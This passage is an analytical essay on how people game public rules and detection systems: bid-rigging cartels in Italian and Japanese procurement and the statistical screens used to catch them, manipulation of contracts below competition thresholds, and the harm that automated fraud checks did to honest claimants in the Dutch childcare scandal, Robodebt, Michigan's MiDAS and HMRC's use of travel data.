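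### Credits promoted on social media

The most recent American wave looks more like the Australian one, because many participants claim in their own names. From 2022 the IRS saw a surge of people claiming credits they had heard about on social media. One was the fuel tax credit, which is mainly for fuel used off the road in farming and other businesses. Another was a pandemic credit for self-employed people who had missed work because they were ill or caring for family. Wage earners claimed it by describing themselves as self-employed.

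A filter built to detect stolen identities does little to catch false claims for tax credits when the name, address and bank account are genuine. The false part is one line on the return, and no employer or bank reports whether the taxpayer ran a tractor or was self-employed and ill. The IRS can still check that line against the rest of the return. For example, a fuel credit of several thousand dollars makes little sense for an office worker with no business income.

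By August 2025 the IRS had imposed more than 32,000 penalties over such claims, totalling more than $162 million, or about $5,000 each, the fixed penalty for a frivolous return. The person who signed the return owes the penalty, even if a promoter or preparer suggested the claim and took a share of the refund.

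## Bidders and the rules of public procurement

A firm that depends on public contracts encounters the same decision rule far more often than a taxpayer or benefit applicant does. In a typical tender for road repairs, a public body describes the job and sets a reserve price, the most it will pay. Firms submit sealed bids, and the public body picks the winner using a rule it announced in advance. In a first-price auction, the lowest bid wins. Other rules combine the price with a mark for quality or, as in Italy, favour a bid close to the average.

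Japan's infrastructure ministry awards about 9,000 construction contracts a year, worth about $17 billion, according to *A Field Experiment on Antitrust Compliance* (Kawai and Nakabayashi, 2024). *Robust Screens for Non-Competitive Bidding in Procurement Auctions* (Chassang, Kawai and colleagues, 2021) covers about 7,100 smaller auctions held by Japanese cities, in which the average bidder took part 23 times and won three. All the bids became public afterwards, so bidders could see what every rival had offered and how much more they could have charged, whereas a benefit claimant learns only what the agency decided. The bidders also met the same rivals repeatedly, so they could agree to cooperate and punish anyone who broke the agreement.

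### Contracts just under a threshold

Public bodies usually have to hold an open competition only for contracts above a certain value, because a full tender for a few office chairs would cost more than it saved. The officials who write the tender also estimate its value, so they control whether the rule applies. Suppose open competition starts at €100,000 and an official wants a particular builder to renovate a school for €180,000. The official, rather than the builder, can exploit the rule by splitting the work into two contracts of €90,000 each.

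A Czech reform let public bodies choose which firms to invite for contracts valued below new thresholds. Palguta and Pertold (2017), in *Manipulation of Procurement Contracts*, found that contracts for construction and services then bunched just below those thresholds. Contracts for goods bunched less, perhaps because a car has a list price, while officials can change the value of a renovation by changing what it includes. The probability that a firm with anonymous owners won tripled among the manipulated contracts. Officials have little innocent reason to prefer such firms, whose owners could be their friends or relatives. The pattern suggests favouritism but does not prove it for any one contract.

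Officials sometimes change the threshold instead of the contract. IACRC's *Red Flag*, a guide for fraud investigators, gives the example of project staff who raise the usual limit for awards without competition from $50,000 to $100,000.

Officials may also avoid a threshold for good reasons. According to a column on VoxEU, an economics site, Italy regulates procurement more strictly than most countries, so officials who get around the rules might use their freedom to buy better, or might abuse it. The Italian research behind the column found manipulation in administrations led by appointed officials but not in those led by elected ones. Manipulated contracts attracted fewer bidders, but the work took less time and had smaller cost overruns. When a reform moved the threshold and reduced the manipulation, results got worse. Bunching therefore shows that officials are avoiding open competition,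 but it does not show whether the public is worse off.

### Auctions won by a bid near the average

When a contract goes to the lowest bidder, the winner may have bid too low to finish the job. A public body that rejects suspiciously low bids case by case invites accusations of corruption, so some governments instead use a formula that selects a bid near the average.

In the simplest version, firms offer a discount on the reserve price, and the discount closest to the average wins. If six independent firms offer 10, 11, 12, 13, 14 and 15 percent, the average is 12.5, and the firms at 12 and 13 tie. If a group of four firms then joins the auction, with three offering 25 percent and the fourth offering 16.7, the average rises to 16.67 and the fourth firm wins. The group submitted the 25 percent bids, which had no chance of winning, only to raise the average.

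*Detecting Bidders Groups in Collusive Auctions* (Conley and Decarolis, 2016) describes a more elaborate rule, which Italy required for almost all public works contracts below €5 million from 1999 to 2006. Officials set aside the highest and lowest 10 percent of the discounts and averaged the rest. They then averaged the remaining discounts that were above this first average. The bidder with the highest discount below the second average won. With 50 bidders offering 1 percent, 2 percent and so on up to 50, the first average is 25.5, the second is 35.5, and the bidder at 35 wins.

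A group can still manipulate the rule when officials discard the most extreme bids. In the ten-bid example, officials would discard the 10 and one of the 25s. The first average would be 16.5, the second 22.2, and the group would still win with its 16.7. It could also have won with 15.1, charging more for the same job. The group must be large enough that officials do not discard all of its extreme bids. With 50 bidders, it needs seven members: five whose bids officials discard, one whose bid remains and raises the average, and one to win.

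The rule also discourages independent firms from offering discounts. If every firm could submit only one bid, the only stable outcome in Conley and Decarolis's model would be that none of them offers a discount. Any firm that offered one would be above the average and lose. With no discounts, all 50 firms would have an equal chance of a contract at the full reserve price. A firm that controls seven bids can do much better by offering a tiny discount with one and larger discounts with the other six.

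Italian law bars two firms with the same majority shareholder from bidding in the same auction, so a firm that wants several bids must set up companies with other nominal owners or find partners. Firms around Turin did both. In 2008 a court there ruled that eight cartels, made up of 95 firms, had rigged the city's roadwork auctions. The evidence included confessions and almost three years of intercepted calls and emails. The cartels accounted for no more than 10 percent of the firms in the market but won about 80 percent of the auctions in the surrounding region between 2000 and 2003. They won 184 of the 276 city auctions that the court examined.

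Bidders knew from experience that the winning discount in Turin would be around 17 or 18 percent. In one auction with 56 bidders, almost everyone offered close to 18 percent, but several members of one cartel offered far larger discounts, which pulled the average up towards a partner's bid. Bidders called such extreme bids "supporting bids". Rival cartels also competed, and one might push the average up while another pushed it down, so an independent firm that bid in the usual range sometimes won.

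Conley and Decarolis used the court's findings to check a statistical test for coordinated bidding. They removed a suspected group's bids from an auction, recalculated the first average, and compared the change with the effect of removing other groups of the same size. A group whose bids moved the average unusually far in auction after auction was probably coordinating. The test detected six of the eight cartels. One of the two it missed had rarely coordinated its bids. The other had 19 members but only five winners, who bid normally and often appeared together, while the firms that placed supporting bids came and went. Because the researchers tested the members who most often bid together, they picked the winners instead of the supporting bidders.

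They then applied their tests to 802 auctions held elsewhere in northern Italy between 2005 and 2010 and estimated that coordinating groups affected at least 30 percent of them.

Despite the convictions, it is hard to judge how much the groups harmed the state. The average winning discount in those 802 auctions was 13 percent, against the zero that theory predicts for independent firms with one bid each, so Conley and Decarolis argue that the groups saved public money. The losers were the independent firms. But in 232 first-price auctions from the same regions and years, the average winning discount was 29 percent. The state would lose part of that extra saving if some of the lowest bidders failed to finish their work, which the average rule was meant to prevent.

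Under European Union pressure, Italy moved many contracts from average-bid to first-price auctions between 2006 and 2011. The average number of bidders per auction was 51 under the old format and seven under the new one. Of the 774 firms that left the market, 159 belonged to groups that the tests had flagged. Companies that existed only to move the average bid no longer had a use, so the fall in bidder numbers overstated the loss of competition. Italy allowed average-bid auctions again in 2011, and signs of coordinated bidding returned.

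### Missing bids in Japan

Firms can also rig first-price auctions. A cartel chooses which member will win at a high price, and the others submit higher bids that are meant to lose. An earlier analysis by Kawai and Nakabayashi, summarised by Competition Policy International, identified about 1,000 firms whose bidding for Japanese government construction work between 2003 and 2006 was inconsistent with competition. These firms won about 7,600 projects worth $8.6 billion, close to a fifth of the total number of projects.

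Competition authorities in Brazil, South Korea, Switzerland and Britain look for cartels using screens, which are statistical tests that pick out suspicious bidding patterns. Much like a risk score, a screen shows investigators where to look, but it is rarely enough to convict anyone.

Chassang and colleagues based theirs on an unusual gap in the data. For each bid, they calculated the distance to the best rival bid as a share of the reserve price. Very few bidders lost by a tiny margin, both in the city auctions and in about 78,000 national ones.

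Suppose the reserve price is 100, the winner bids 94 and the next bid is 97. The winner could have bid 96 and still won. Any firm can bid too low like this once, but a competitive firm that does so regularly will notice from the published results and raise its bids. A competitive firm that raises its bids by 1 percent should lose at least 1 percent of its wins, but in parts of the Japanese data firms would have lost almost none. Chassang and colleagues proved that competition cannot produce the extreme form of this pattern, whatever the firms know about each other's costs. The proof assumes that winning one contract does not change a firm's costs on the next, which is doubtful for a builder with a full order book.

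Other evidence supports their reading. The gap was much smaller among bids below 80 percent of the reserve price, where collusion is less likely. Japan's competition authority investigated four bidding rings in the national data, and in three of them the gap disappeared after the investigation began. The fourth ring, which supplied pre-stressed concrete, denied the charges and seems to have kept colluding for some time.

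### Cartels that adapt to the screen

A cartel that knows how a screen works can change its bids in response. *Screening Adaptive Cartels* (Ortner, Chassang and colleagues, 2022) examines the effects of this adaptation, starting with a case in which the screen makes matters worse.

A screen meant to detect cartels can help firms form one. Suppose an authority investigates every firm in an industry whenever the winning price changes sharply, because such a change can mean that a cartel has formed or collapsed. Suppose also that the firms are too impatient to form a cartel by themselves, because each would rather undercut the others today than wait for its share of later contracts. With the screen in place, they can agree that if anyone undercuts, everyone will cut prices sharply, which triggers the screen and brings penalties on them all. If the penalties are large enough, nobody undercuts,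 and prices stay so steady that the screen doesn't detect the cartel keeping them high.

As a remedy, Ortner and colleagues propose safe tests, which a competitive firm will almost always pass, given enough auctions, however its rivals behave. A cartel can't use the threat of such a test to keep members from leaving, because a member who leaves and bids competitively will almost always pass it.

One safe test looks for too many near-ties. Preparing a bid costs money, so a competitive firm bids only if it expects a reasonable margin on the contracts it wins. If it often lost narrowly, it could win far more work by cutting its price slightly. Cartel members lack this incentive. In the model's simplest case, two members with the same costs maximise their profit by both bidding the reserve price and letting chance decide the winner, and their tied bids fail the test.

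To pass the screen, colluding firms must sometimes accept a lower price, which can break their agreement. Suppose two firms face a reserve price of 100, preparing a bid costs each of them 4, and the work itself costs nothing. Each firm values a contract in the next auction at 52.2 percent of one today. If they share the work at 100, each earns an average of 46 per auction, worth 96.2 in total after discounting later auctions. A firm that undercuts earns 96 now and nothing afterwards, so the cartel just survives. If passing the screen lowers the average winning price to 90, sharing is worth 85.8 and undercutting 86, so cheating is more profitable.

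The cartel in that example was barely stable. More patient firms could keep colluding, but at the lower price. The screen therefore costs the cartel money even if it never catches anyone. Ortner and colleagues show that safe tests would catch few cartels, because those that persist learn to pass them.

They found signs of such learning in about 400 auctions held by the Japanese city of Tsuchiura between 2007 and 2009, where earlier research had found collusion. Bidders avoided both close bids and winning bids near the reserve price, as a cartel would if it were trying to evade a screen for near-ties. But avoiding close bids leaves the gap that Chassang and colleagues' test detects, so a cartel that evades one test can be caught by the other.

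Ortner and colleagues call this evidence suggestive, and there is another possible explanation. *The Value of Privacy in Cartels* (Kawai, Nakabayashi and Ortner, 2025) studies a ring that kept the winning bid secret from its designated losers when it feared they would cheat. Losers who don't know the winning bid have to bid well above it, which could also leave a gap, even if the cartel wasn't trying to evade a screen.

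### Telling firms that they failed

Kawai and Nakabayashi directly tested whether firms adapt by telling suspected firms about a screen. By then, the ministry scored each bid by dividing a quality mark by the price, and the highest score won. When two competing bidders almost tie on score, either could have won, so their prices should match on average. For many firms, the narrowly losing bids were clearly higher than the narrowly winning ones. From 1,143 firms that failed a first statistical check, the researchers picked about 240 with the clearest patterns.

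In February 2019 they wrote to 106 of these firms, chosen partly at random. Each letter explained the test and showed the firm its own results beside those of a large construction company that had been prosecuted for bid-rigging. In a 2023 draft under the same title, Kawai and Nakabayashi reported the strength of the evidence against each set of firms as a t-statistic. Values above about 2 rarely arise by chance. The t-statistic fell from 8.25 to 1.56 for the firms that got letters, but barely changed for the others, from 5.80 to 5.66.

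The firms had apparently kept colluding but stopped bidding in ways that looked suspicious. Winning prices usually fall when a cartel breaks up, but these did not. Losing bidders more often submitted bids that could not win because they were above the reserve price. Firms that won narrowly still tended to have had less work recently than firms that lost narrowly, a sign that they were taking turns.

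These firms had little reason to stop, because the letters came from academics who could not fine them. Most of the bidding rings under official investigation did change. Kawai and Nakabayashi argue that to pass this test a cartel had to lower the winning bid or have its losers bid above the reserve price, and bids with no chance of winning are themselves a well-known warning sign. They conclude that several screens work better together than one alone. The 2023 draft adds that regulators should be careful about how much detail they share with the firms they suspect.

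The design of the auction can also make a cartel harder to run. Ortner, Chassang and colleagues (2025), in *Scoring and Cartel Discipline in Procurement Auctions*, found that winning bids fell significantly when the ministry introduced subjective quality marks, and that competition alone doesn't explain the fall. They argue that cartel members could no longer easily tell whether a partner had cheated or had received a generous mark. Openly adding randomness to the awards might have a similar effect, but public bodies avoid it because they have to show that their awards are transparent.

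### Published risk indicators in Ukraine

Screens for collusion examine bidders, but many governments and campaigners also publish indicators that cover the whole purchase, including the buyer's part in it. *Red flags in public procurement* (Salazar, 2024), an Open Contracting Partnership guide, sets out methods that anyone can apply to public data, and people planning a corrupt tender can read them too.

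Prozorro is Ukraine's online procurement system. The country had about 40,000 public buyers, whose purchases came to 13 to 15 percent of national income in 2021, according to the EBRD's *The impact of the Prozorro procurement system on the Ukrainian economy*. Transparency International Ukraine's *The new electronic monitoring tool for ProZorro is launched* (2017) reports that the system began using 16 automatic risk indicators in August 2017, with more than 60 planned. They flagged savings of more than 60 percent, suppliers with a single customer, and purchases divided into too many lots. At one nuclear power plant the system flagged 884 of 1,334 purchases, or two-thirds, which gives an inspector little help in choosing among them.

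The developers suggested that buyers run their own tenders through the indicators to find faults and avoid problems, according to the Ukraine Crisis Media Center. Honest buyers can correct badly written tenders this way, but dishonest buyers can also learn which features to change before publishing, without first making a failed attempt.

Transparency International Ukraine also runs a monitoring project called Dozorro. In November 2018 it presented a test version of software that learns to identify tenders with a high risk of corruption (Transparency International Ukraine, *DOZORRO artificial intelligence to find violations in ProZorro*, 2018). A learned model gives buyers no list of cut-offs to read, although they can still notice which tenders attract complaints. By Transparency International Ukraine's own count, the project's team has processed about 41,000 risky tenders since November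 2017, sent about 37,000 appeals to buyers and authorities, and "fixed" more than 5,800 tenders, about one in seven of those processed. Some buyers therefore gave way when challenged, but the figures don't measure whether others wrote their tenders to avoid attention.

Newer indicators would make that easier to measure. In late 2025 the think tank StateWatch and Prozorro added one that flags any contract with three or more amendments. A buyer who wants to raise a price without triggering the flag can stop at two amendments and make each one larger. If buyers do this, contracts with exactly two amendments should become more common after the indicator's launch, and researchers could look for that change as they look for bunching below a threshold.

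A buyer can also avoid tendering altogether. Transparency International Ukraine's *Public Procurement* (2026) describes a Dozorro study of the legal grounds that buyers give for directly awarding contracts worth more than the threshold for competition. War gives many buyers a real reason to do so. But indicators based on the number of lots or the size of the saving are of little use when there was no tender.

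## How tighter detection harms honest claimants

An agency that is losing money to gaming usually starts checking more claims, and many of the people it then checks are honest. How much this harms them depends partly on how accurately the agency selects claims, but more on what it does to the people whose claims it selects.

### When fraudsters adapt and honest people don't

Suppose an agency receives 100,000 claims, of which 2,000 are fraudulent. Its model flags 80 percent of the fraudulent claims and 2 percent of the honest ones. The fraudsters then learn what the model looks for, and it flags only 30 percent of their claims. Under pressure to catch more fraud, the agency lowers its cut-off for flagging a claim. Suppose this raises the catch rate to 50 percent and the share of honest claims flagged to 6 percent.

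| | Fraudulent claims flagged | Honest claims flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 1,600 | 1,960 | 45% |
| After fraudsters adapt | 600 | 1,960 | 23% |
| After the agency lowers the cut-off | 1,000 | 5,880 | 15% |

Adaptation alone leaves the number of honest claims flagged at 1,960. The extra harm comes when the agency responds by lowering the cut-off, which catches 400 more fraudulent claims but flags 3,920 more honest ones, almost ten for each extra fraudulent one.

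A model can be useful even if most of its flags are wrong. A Danish agency used a model to flag people who had moved abroad while still claiming benefits, and Amnesty International found that 90 percent of the cases opened because of it turned out not to be fraud (Fortune, 2024). In the example above, picking claims at random would be wrong 98 percent of the time, so a model that is wrong 90 percent of the time could still help staff choose which files to read, but it is a terrible basis for stopping someone's rent money. Amnesty also objected that the Danish model used citizenship as an input, which would remain a problem even if most of the flags were right.

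### Models trained on investigated claims

An agency knows for certain that a claim was wrong only if somebody investigated it, so it tends to train its models on investigated claims. Those records reflect the investigators' habits as well as the claimants' behaviour.

Suppose staff investigate 1,000 claims from each of two neighbourhoods, and 100 in each set contain an error. Staff distrust the first neighbourhood, so they spend a day on each of its claims and find 90 of the errors. They spend half an hour on each claim from the second and find 30. A model trained on these results will rate the first neighbourhood as three times as risky, although the true error rates are the same. The agency then sends staff more claims from the first neighbourhood, they find more errors there, and the next version of the model is trained on data that seems to confirm the difference.

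Counting every uninvestigated claim as honest makes groups that are checked more often look riskier. If staff check 2,000 of 10,000 claims from one group and 200 of 10,000 from another, and 2 percent are wrong in both, they will find 40 wrong claims in the first group and 4 in the second, so the first group will look ten times as risky.

The records also leave out any type of fraud that nobody investigated, such as fraud by claimants who have learned to get past the current checks. They over-represent clumsy fraudsters and honest people who made mistakes, and a model retrained on the records gets better at finding both. Random audits reduce the problem if staff examine every audited claim equally thoroughly.

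### The Dutch childcare allowance affair

The Netherlands reimburses part of parents' childcare costs, up to 96 percent for those on low incomes. The tax authority pays this allowance in advance and works out the exact entitlement afterwards, so parents who estimated wrongly have to pay some of it back.

In 2013 Dutch journalists revealed that gangs had been bringing Bulgarians into the country just long enough to register an address, open a bank account and claim allowances, mainly for rent and health insurance. By the time anyone checked, the claimants had gone home. The reported loss was about €4 million, and the scandal led to calls for the responsible minister to resign.

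*Evaluatie IST en Fraude* (2017), an official document published on berthub.eu, reports that the tax authority responded to the fraud in part by running all rent and childcare claims, new and current, through a risk model every month. The model ranked the riskiest for review. Parents who used childcare therefore came under suspicion after a fraud that had mostly involved other allowances.

Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) reports that the model had a self-learning element, so it could adjust how it worked without programmers writing the changes. One of its inputs was whether the applicant had Dutch citizenship. Dutch News' *Tax office algorithm led to racial profiling* (2021) reports Amnesty's finding that this gave non-citizens higher risk scores. The staff who reviewed the selected cases could not see what had produced a score.

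The authority immediately suspended payments to any family it selected. Officials asked parents for more evidence but routinely refused to say what was missing. A reviewer could label someone a fraudster for any error, however small. The authority had to recover enough money to cover the cost of its new methods, so it benefited from finding fraud even where there was none.

The worst damage came from the way the authority calculated debts. If a contract lacked a signature, or a parent had paid their own share late or incompletely, it could reclaim the entire allowance. Suppose a low-income family had childcare costs of €20,000 a year, of which the state paid €19,200 and the parents owed €800. If the parents paid only €700, a proportionate rule would put the real cost at €19,900, and they would have to repay €96. Under the all-or-nothing rule, they would have to repay €19,200, or €57,600 if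 the same thing happened three years in a row.

Administrative courts upheld this approach until October 2019, when the Council of State, the highest administrative court, abandoned it. The government resigned over the affair in January 2021 and promised every victim at least €30,000.

### How many families the Dutch state harmed

Amnesty International's *Dutch childcare benefit scandal an urgent wake-up call to ban racist algorithms* (2021) reports that tens of thousands of parents and caregivers, mostly from low-income families and disproportionately from ethnic minorities, were falsely accused of fraud. More than 69,000 people applied for redress, and the government had assessed all of them by the end of 2025, according to a document published by the Dutch parliament, the Staten-Generaal. Payments averaged about €40,400 and totalled more than €1.7 billion, according to answers to questions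 in the upper house (Eerste Kamer, 2026). Dividing the total by the average suggests that the government recognised roughly 42,000 parents as victims.

That may be far too many. In June 2026 the newspaper NRC, citing seven people closely involved in the assessments, reported that at least 20,000 parents had received compensation without being victims. According to Hart van Nederland's *Duizenden toeslagenouders kregen onterecht compensatie, hoeven niets terug te betalen* (2026), the finance ministry did not explicitly deny this, but said that nobody could give a reliable number without reassessing every file. The government does not plan to reclaim the money. NRC also found that senior officials and politicians had delayed help for the real victims by ignoring internal warnings.

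Many of those victims are still waiting. In September 2026, a foundation that handles claims for additional damage was settling about 300 a month and needed to reach 675 to make everyone an offer by the end of 2027, according to Hart van Nederland's *Toeslagenherstel dreigt weer te vertragen, staatssecretaris grijpt opnieuw in* (2026). In November 2026, a court in The Hague held the state liable for harm to a victim's children. Three members of parliament have asked the government about the ruling (Van Dijk, Ergin and Mathlouti, *Een uitspraak van de Rechtbank Den Haag*, 2026).

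### The model's share of the blame

Amnesty, which has criticised the Dutch model more than anyone, calls it a small but important part of the affair. Two thought experiments help to separate the causes of the harm.

If the tax authority had kept the all-or-nothing rule but picked families at random, some families with perfect paperwork would have escaped review and others would have been reviewed instead. The burden would have fallen less heavily on people without Dutch citizenship, but any selected family with a missing signature would still have owed the whole allowance. If the authority had instead kept the model and reclaimed debts in proportion, a parent who had underpaid by €100 would have owed €96. Families would still have lost payments while officials reviewed their files, and the selection would still have been discriminatory.

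I therefore think most of the financial ruin came from the law and the way officials and judges applied it. The model affected who suffered, but families could also lose their allowance without a risk score. In 2017 the Dutch ombudsman reported on 232 families who had lost theirs because investigators suspected the childminding agency they used.

The Dutch House of Representatives' inquiry reached a similar view in *Blind voor mens en recht* (2024). It found that flawed laws removed the distinction between fraud and mistakes, budget pressure encouraged officials to look for fraud where there was none, and the courts failed to protect people. It blamed members of parliament and journalists for driving the tough policy. It also found that risk selection and data sharing had violated the rights to privacy and equal treatment.

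The law would have done less harm, though, if the authority had rarely checked families' paperwork. Because the authority screened every claim monthly, it applied the harsh rule to many more people.

### Three scandals without much gaming

The Dutch crackdown began with a fraud by people who had learned how the system paid out. Adaptation by claimants played little or no part in the next three cases, in which agencies misread ordinary data about honest people.

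Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, compared the earnings people had reported to the benefits agency each fortnight with their annual income in tax records. When the two didn't match and the person couldn't explain the difference, the scheme divided the annual figure by 26 and treated the result as their earnings for every fortnight. A student might have earned A$1,000 a fortnight for half a year, then lost the job and claimed benefits for the other half. Her annual income was A$13,000, so the scheme would have treated her as having hidden A$500 of earnings in each fortnight on benefits. To disprove this, she would have needed payslips that could be several years old.

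The government unlawfully demanded about A$1.76 billion from some 433,000 people and collected A$751 million from 381,000 of them, according to the Federal Court judge who approved a settlement in 2021. Some of them may have been overpaid, but averaging their income could not establish that. The government had conceded in November 2019 that debts based only on averaging were unlawful. It refunded the money and paid A$112 million under the settlement, and in 2025 it agreed to pay another A$475 million. A royal commission in 2023 condemned the scheme as neither fair nor legal.

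Michigan's MiDAS system, introduced in October 2013, went further and issued fraud findings. It looked for discrepancies between unemployment claims and employers' records, and sometimes spread a worker's earnings evenly over a quarter, much as Robodebt did over a year. It then sent questions to the claimant's online account, which many people no longer used. Anyone who didn't answer within ten days could automatically be found to have committed fraud, with a penalty of four times the overpayment and 12 percent interest. The state took the money from wages and tax refunds.

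The state later reviewed the findings made up to August 2015. About 85 percent of some 40,200 fully automatic findings were wrong, as were 44 percent of some 22,600 that involved staff. The error rate may have remained high with staff involved because they were working from the same misleading discrepancies. Michigan refunded about $21 million and agreed in 2022 to pay $20 million to settle a class action.

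### Flight records and Child Benefit

The British case is the most instructive of the three because HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), the tax authority, had tested a better version of its check first. HMRC pays Child Benefit to about 6.9 million families, who generally have to live in the UK, but some move away without telling it. To find them, HMRC asked the Home Office to match claimants against airline passenger records and identify those who seemed to have left for 12 weeks or more.

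The National Audit Office's *HMRC's use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026) reports that in a 2024 pilot, experienced staff first checked payroll records for signs that the person was still working in Britain, which removed 12 percent of the matches. HMRC then opened 3,656 enquiries and judged 61 percent of the claims ineligible, compared with 50 percent in its other Child Benefit checks.

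The experienced staff were not available for the full rollout in August 2025, so HMRC used temporary workers. It decided that the payroll check was too difficult for them and moved it to the end of the process. Operational staff made that decision in a workshop, with no formal risk assessment. The matching also covered absences over five years instead of one, which HMRC noticed only after the rollout had begun. As in the pilot, HMRC suspended payments before questioning claimants. For trips to most European countries, it sent claimants an untested 14-page letter with more than 70 questions.

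The flight records had known errors. They included passengers who booked and then cancelled. They missed the return journeys of people who flew out and came home by ferry or train, or who flew from Belfast, flew back to Dublin and drove over the border. HMRC even opened enquiries into claims for children born after the supposed absence.

HMRC suspended payments to 23,794 families before it stopped opening enquiries at the end of October. The latest figures are in a letter to MPs from its chief executive, Marks (2026). About 14,400 of the families were eligible and 9,300, or 39 percent, were not. In Northern Ireland, 744 of 826 were eligible. About 1,600 of the eligible families did not get confirmation that they were eligible until after December.

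Both totals are a little uncertain. HMRC began letting people confirm their eligibility by phone without documents, so a few of the 14,400 may not have qualified. It also ended payments to people who never replied, some of whom may have been entitled. The number it counted as ineligible fell from 9,600 in March to 9,300 in July as people challenged its decisions.

HMRC restored the payroll check within weeks, automatically reinstated 5,327 payments by mid-November and apologised. By April 2026 it had paid £3,200 in compensation to 51 people, about £63 each. Since March it has given people a month to reply before suspending payments. It has closed about 650 of the new cases, and almost half of those claims were ineligible. This early figure comes from a small number of cases, but it suggests that HMRC can protect more honest families while finding a higher proportion of wrong claims.

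None of the three cases involved a sophisticated learned model. All three agencies put the burden of proof on the claimant and treated a mismatch between two databases as if it were already evidence against them. California similarly froze 1.1 million unemployment claims based on fraud scores.

### How much fraud the public will accept

Governments rarely say how many honest people they would turn away to stop one fraudulent claim. Moynihan's *What Does the Public Actually Think About the Access-Fraud Tradeoff?* describes a survey in which Sebastian Jilke of Georgetown University and colleagues asked 2,250 Americans how many ineligible recipients they would accept if less paperwork let 1,000 more eligible people receive a benefit. The average answer was about 192.

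Someone who will accept at most 192 wrong payments to help 1,000 eligible people treats one wrong payment as about as bad as five eligible people going without. I therefore don't read this as a high premium on access, as Jilke and his colleague Elizabeth Bell do. It is quite different from the principle in criminal law that it is better for ten guilty people to go free than for one innocent person to suffer.

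The ratio can be applied to the example at the start of this section, on the harsh assumption that every flagged honest claimant loses the benefit. The original model flags 1.2 honest claims for each fraudulent one, rising to 3.3 after the fraudsters adapt. Both figures are below five, so the average respondent would keep the model. Lowering the cut-off flags nearly ten more honest claims for each extra fraudulent one, so the average respondent would reject the lower cut-off.

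Respondents also disagreed more than the average suggests. According to Route Fifty's *How governments can balance fraud prevention with benefit accessibility*, 1,021 respondents would vote against reducing documentation requirements and 941 would vote for it. A minority willing to accept many wrong payments could produce an average of 192 even if most people would accept very few. Republicans' answers also depended on the wording. They would accept about 3 ineligible recipients when the question was about "welfare", 16 when it was about food stamps and 107 when it was about unemployment insurance, while Democrats and independents answered consistently. The question was about people who miss out on a benefit, and respondents might answer quite differently if it mentioned false accusations or a bill for €57,600.

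For *The Marginal Disutility from Corruption in Social Programs* (2023), Gaduh, Hanna and Olken surveyed more than 28,000 programme administrators and 19,000 beneficiaries in Indonesia and found much more tolerance of losses. Respondents would accept $2 of extra losses for an extra $1 of aid. But mentioning corruption lowered their opinion of a programme as much as cutting its aid by over 20 percent, and the amount of corruption made little difference. If voters elsewhere react the same way, a €4 million fraud can do nearly as much political damage as a far larger one.

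### How lax checks hurt claimants

People who defend tighter checks argue that weak checks also harm honest claimants. The American relief fund that paid $1,000 per employee, for example, ran out of money while more than six million eligible applicants were still waiting, after inflated headcounts had used up billions of dollars.

Fraud scandals also provoke crackdowns that affect honest claimants. In Minnesota, criminals stole $250 million from a child nutrition programme. Jilke and Bell describe how a video alleging fraud at Minneapolis daycare centres then went viral, and within days the federal government froze the state's daycare funding. Within two weeks the freeze had grown to $10 billion across five states. State officials who visited the nine centres in the video found them operating as expected. The families who stood to lose their childcare had no part in the earlier fraud.

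Some checks put very little burden on honest people. *Screen Now, Save Later?* (Aman-Rana, Gingerich and Sukhtankar, 2023) found that Paycheck Protection Program borrowers with a chequered history were much more likely than others to ask for smaller loans to avoid the extra documents. The paper estimates that the screening prevented at least $744 million of fraud losses without unduly burdening legitimate firms. But those firms had accounts and payroll records to hand, which a parent on a low income with irregular work may not have.

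Early checks can also protect people who have made honest mistakes. After a first Child Benefit claim, HMRC may not contact a family again until the child turns 16. Suppose a couple with one child moves abroad and doesn't realise that the payments should stop. At the 2026-27 rate of £27.05 a week, they would owe about £325 if HMRC noticed after 12 weeks and about £7,000 if it noticed after five years.

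## Training models that expect manipulation

An agency can also prepare for gaming before it starts by working out how claimants will react to a rule and choosing the rule accordingly, which computer scientists call strategic classification. In *Strategic Classification*, Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2016) describe it as a game in which the agency first announces its rule. Each claimant then submits the version of the claim that brings the largest payment after subtracting the cost of changing it, which can include effort, forged documents and the risk of a penalty. The agency knows these costs, so it can calculate the response to any rule before announcing one.

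### Raising the threshold

Suppose a benefit worth $500 goes to people with a need score of 60 or more, and each point of misreporting costs a claimant $100 in effort and risk. The payment covers the cost of misreporting for anyone up to five points short, so the agency pays people with true scores of 55 or more. If it foresees this, it can raise the threshold to 65.

| True score | Entitled | Threshold of 60 | Threshold of 65 |
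|---|---|---|---|
| 57 | No | Adds 3 points, keeps $200 | Would need 8 points at $800, gets nothing |
| 62 | Yes | Reports truthfully, gets $500 | Adds 3 points, keeps $200 |
| 67 | Yes | Reports truthfully, gets $500 | Reports truthfully, gets $500 |

The higher threshold pays exactly the right people, because everyone entitled can still reach it and nobody below 60 would gain by doing so. But people with true scores from 60 to 64 now have to misreport to get money they are due, and the cost of misreporting uses up part of it. In *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification*, Milli, Miller and colleagues (2019) call this cost the social burden. They proved that, in their model, the burden rises whenever the institution gains by making its rule more robust to gaming.

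Many people won't lie, and they do even worse. Suppose 100 people are at each whole-number score, and half of the people at each score never misreport. With the threshold at 60, the agency wrongly pays 250 people who score from 55 to 59. With the threshold at 65, it refuses 250 honest people who score from 60 to 64.

The calculation also assumes that misreporting costs everyone the same. If a good preparer cuts the cost to $50 a point, a client with a true score of 55 can still reach 65 for $500. Someone without help who pays $200 a point can add only two points for that amount, so they can't reach 65 from a true score of 62, even if they are willing to lie. With the higher threshold, the system then refuses some entitled people and still pays some who aren't entitled.

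### Retraining until the data settle

Most agencies take the simpler approach of training a model on past claims and retraining it on newer ones when its performance drops, as DWP does with its advances model. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) studies this kind of retraining when a model's predictions change the data they are about. A model has reached a stable point if it is the best fit to the data that people produce in response to it, so retraining gives the same model again.

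Suppose an agency pays a standard travel allowance and resets it each year to the average cost that claimants reported the year before. Honest reports would average $100, but each dollar of allowance leads claimants to report 50 cents more. An allowance of $100 produces average reports of $150, which become the next allowance. The allowance then rises to $175 and $187.50, and eventually settles at $200. If each dollar led claimants to report $1.10 more, the allowance would rise from $100 to $210, $331 and $464, and keep growing without settling.

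Perdomo and colleagues proved that repeated retraining settles on a single stable point if ε < γ/β. Here ε measures how far the data move when the model changes by one unit, γ measures how sharply the prediction error curves upwards around the best model, and β limits how fast the slope of that error can change. In the travel example, which fits an average by squared error, γ and β are equal, so retraining settles if reports rise by less than a dollar for each dollar added to the allowance.

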